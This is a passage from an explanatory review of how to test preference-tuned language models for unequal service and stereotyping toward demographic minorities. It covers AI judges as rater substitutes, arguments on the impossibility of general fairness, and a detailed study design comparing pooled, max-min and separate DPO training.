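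If people's agreement is 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, the test allows the replacement to raise disagreement from 0.60 to just under 0.66, so agreement must stay above 0.34. About 100 items are often enough. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in only 71 of 201 cases. They advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is too little shared judgement for a model to preserve.

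A model can pass this test and still misjudge a minority. If nine-tenths of the raters come from the majority, a model that always sides with the majority will usually increase agreement. This risk is realistic because Occhipinti and colleagues found that judges given no demographic profile came closest to white, college-educated raters. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest running the test separately within each group. That takes about 300 ratings per group, with three members judging each of 100 items.

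Agreement among AI judges can't replace ratings from people. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) used three models as the only raters of 43,050 prompts adapted from DICES. It reports a reliability of 0.87 and low sensitivity to demographics, and concludes that such evaluation is "demographically robust". But models can agree because they make the same errors. Combinations of race and gender affected people's ratings in DICES, so low sensitivity may mean that the models' ratings missed real differences.

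Comparisons with people can also make a model look better than it is. Software-engineering studies often compare a model's rating with the median of several people's ratings, which is steadier than any one person's. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) gave people the same advantage by comparing each person with the median of the others. Under this comparison, the best models from the original studies agreed with the panel less well than a person did on all three benchmarks. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

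AI judges have their own biases, which could hide a small effect. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four open model families favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed 55 percent of the verdicts. A judge should therefore come from a different family than the tested models and see every pair in both orders.

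### Which groups to test, and who chooses them

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that no general-purpose model can be fair to every group in every use. It examines several established definitions of fairness and finds that none carries over to such models from narrow systems like those that score loan applications.

- Fairness through unawareness means leaving a sensitive characteristic out of the data. Ordinary text is full of such characteristics, and models can infer an author's age, gender or location from writing alone. Removing them also destroys meaning. If Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, a text that omits Portugal no longer explains why.
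- Group fairness means equal rates of some outcome, such as errors, across the groups in a defined population. A chatbot has no single outcome and no single population. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair across every population it might be used on.
- Fair representations are internal descriptions of people from which developers have removed a characteristic. Gender should not affect a loan but can be essential to medical advice, so removing it for one use damages another.

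They add that fairness does not survive combination, since two models that are each fair can form an unfair system.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is conceptual and not developed mathematically, that new definitions of fairness might avoid the problems, and that they did not measure how far a model could partly satisfy the existing definitions. Their argument concerns a guarantee of fairness everywhere, which a test for harm doesn't have to provide. Researchers can still find out whether one training method serves Black users worse than another when they ask for medical advice. Anthis and colleagues recommend such context-specific tests, designed with the people affected and informed by developers' data on real use.

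Vladimirova and colleagues argue that comparable evidence matters even more if fairness is left to local rules and users' own settings, because each context then has its own standard. They propose that developers publish a "Fairness Card" with each model, listing the prompts used, the groups and intersections tested, how refusals were treated and whose perspective defines harm. They concede that developers could game the cards by choosing convenient prompts, and that a card can't settle which groups or harms matter. A card would at least show whether a minority had been left out of the testing.

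Researchers cannot test every possible group. Six characteristics with four categories each produce 4,096 combinations, which would take 6.4 million ratings at 1,570 per group. Testing many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a method harms nobody and researchers test 20 groups at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 percent, assuming the tests are independent. The standard correction nearly doubles the ratings needed per group, to about 3,000.

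A short list of groups is therefore better, but Lum and colleagues point out that measurements can't show whether the right groups were chosen. A developer choosing alone could leave out the group most likely to reveal a problem. People at risk of harm from the particular use should help choose the groups, and the researchers should publish the list before training, along with the groups they consider too small to test. They can also search part of the data for minority opinions that don't follow demographic lines, then test any finding on the rest.

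### A complete study

The following design measures unequal service and stereotyping in the same models. It covers only everyday advice in the United States and compares results for Black, Hispanic, Asian and white Americans. Organisations representing the three minority groups help write the prompts and define what counts as demeaning. The researchers publish the full plan before they begin.

Raters from all four groups compare the same pairs of answers. The researchers deliberately vary the answers to include some that minority raters may prefer. They then use the judgements to build two training sets of 8,000 comparisons each. The equal set has 2,000 comparisons from each group. The population set roughly follows the groups' shares of the population, with 4,800 comparisons from white raters, 1,600 from Hispanic raters, 1,040 from Black raters and 560 from Asian raters.

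On each set, the researchers tune one small open model in three ways: ordinary DPO on everyone's comparisons (pooled), group-robust preference optimization (max-min), and DPO on each group's comparisons alone (separate). The max-min model must not receive the rater's group in the prompt, so that all groups really share one model. The researchers train each of the 12 resulting models five times.

| Comparison | What it reveals |
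|---|---|
| Each tuned model with the starting model | Whether a group gained or lost from training |
| Pooled training on the equal set and on the population set | The effect of supplying few comparisons |
| Max-min and pooled training on the same set | The effect of protecting the worst-served group |
| Separate and pooled training on the same set | The effect of giving each group its own model |
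| Separate training on four randomly assembled groups | How unequal the gains would be by chance |

**Unequal service.** New participants from each group read new prompts that reveal no identity. For each prompt, they choose between an answer from a tuned model and one from the starting model, without knowing which is which. The tuned models are the pooled model, the max-min model and the separate model for the participant's own group, and every participant judges all three.

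The main analysis uses the equal set and compares max-min and separate training with pooled training for each of the three minorities. After correction for these six comparisons, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 2,420 independent judgements per group for each method. If each person makes ten judgements per method, and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the test needs 460 people per group, or 1,840 in all. Each person makes 60 choices if they judge the models from both training sets. The estimate is conservative because the same people judge every method, so their personal leanings partly cancel when the methods are compared.

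To test for stereotyping, the same models answer prompts *about* members of the four groups in several formats, such as stories, references and advice. The versions of each prompt differ only in the group named. Each group's separate model also has to answer prompts about the other three groups. Otherwise the study would miss a model that pleases one group by demeaning another.

Detecting a rise in stereotyped answers from 5 to 8 percent takes about 1,630 answers about each group from each model. For 12 tuned models and the starting model, that comes to about 85,000, too many for people to read. An AI judge can screen them if it passes the test of Omar and colleagues within each group. The items used to test the judge should include extra stereotyped answers, since a random hundred might contain only five. Members of the group described then check every answer the judge flags and a random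 sample of the rest. If the judge fails for one group, that group's members have to judge a smaller set of answers themselves, so the study can detect only larger changes for that group. The researchers count refusals separately.

A method harms a minority if, compared with pooled training, it clearly lowers the model's match with the group's preferences or clearly raises stereotyping about the group, regardless of changes in the average across groups or the gap between them. Researchers can call the method safe for that minority only if the confidence intervals exclude both a 5-point loss of match and a 3-point rise in stereotyping. Any other result is inconclusive. The two measures stay separate so that a better match can't offset a rise in stereotyping.
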